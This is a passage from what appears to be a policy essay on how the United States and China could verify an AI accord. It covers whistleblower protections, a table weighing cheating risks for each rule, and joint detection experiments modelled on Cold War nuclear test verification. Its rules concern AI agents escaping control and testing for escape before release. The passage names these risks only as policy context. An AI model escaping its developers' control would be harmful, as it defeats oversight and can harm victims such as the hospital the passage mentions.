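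An accord could require each country to let employees contact an international office privately, forbid retaliation against them, and promise them and their families safe passage abroad. Inspectors could also interview randomly chosen staff without their managers present, so that being interviewed would not by itself mark someone as an informer. China would have to make exceptions to its espionage law, which it broadened in 2023. The United States protects some whistleblowers at home but prosecutes people who give secrets to foreigners, so it would need exceptions too. Both governments would probably find these measures harder to accept than cameras in a data centre.

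### How much cheating matters

Fear of cheating is a good reason to reject only some rules, depending on what a violator would gain and how soon anyone would notice.

| Rule | What a cheater gains | Main check | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn others of escaped agents | Avoids blame | The victim's own records | Investigators can often trace attacks, but not always to a developer |
| Test whether agents can escape before release | A faster launch | Repeating the test | Anyone can test open-weight models; closed ones need the developer's cooperation |
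| Capability ceiling based on compute | Possibly a large lead | Chip counts, re-run samples and interviews | Some parts work, but rival states have not tried them together |
| Speed limit on AI that builds its successor | Possibly a very large lead | Monitoring daily research inside companies | Very little |

The United States and China could start with the first items on this list before solving the problems with the last ones. A late warning about an escaped agent would harm the hospital in Chengdu, but it would not give either country a lasting advantage. Secretly exceeding a ceiling might give one, so neither country should accept a strict ceiling if it has only today's tools to check compliance.

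The United States and China could improve those tools before negotiating a ceiling. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to settle an argument about whether their instruments could check a limit on tests. The treaty setting that limit was signed in 1974, but the two countries did not ratify it until 1990. A similar AI experiment could use a few hundred Nvidia H200 chips, which Washington already allows China to buy. Each side would hide a small training run among ordinary computing work and invite the other's engineers to find it.
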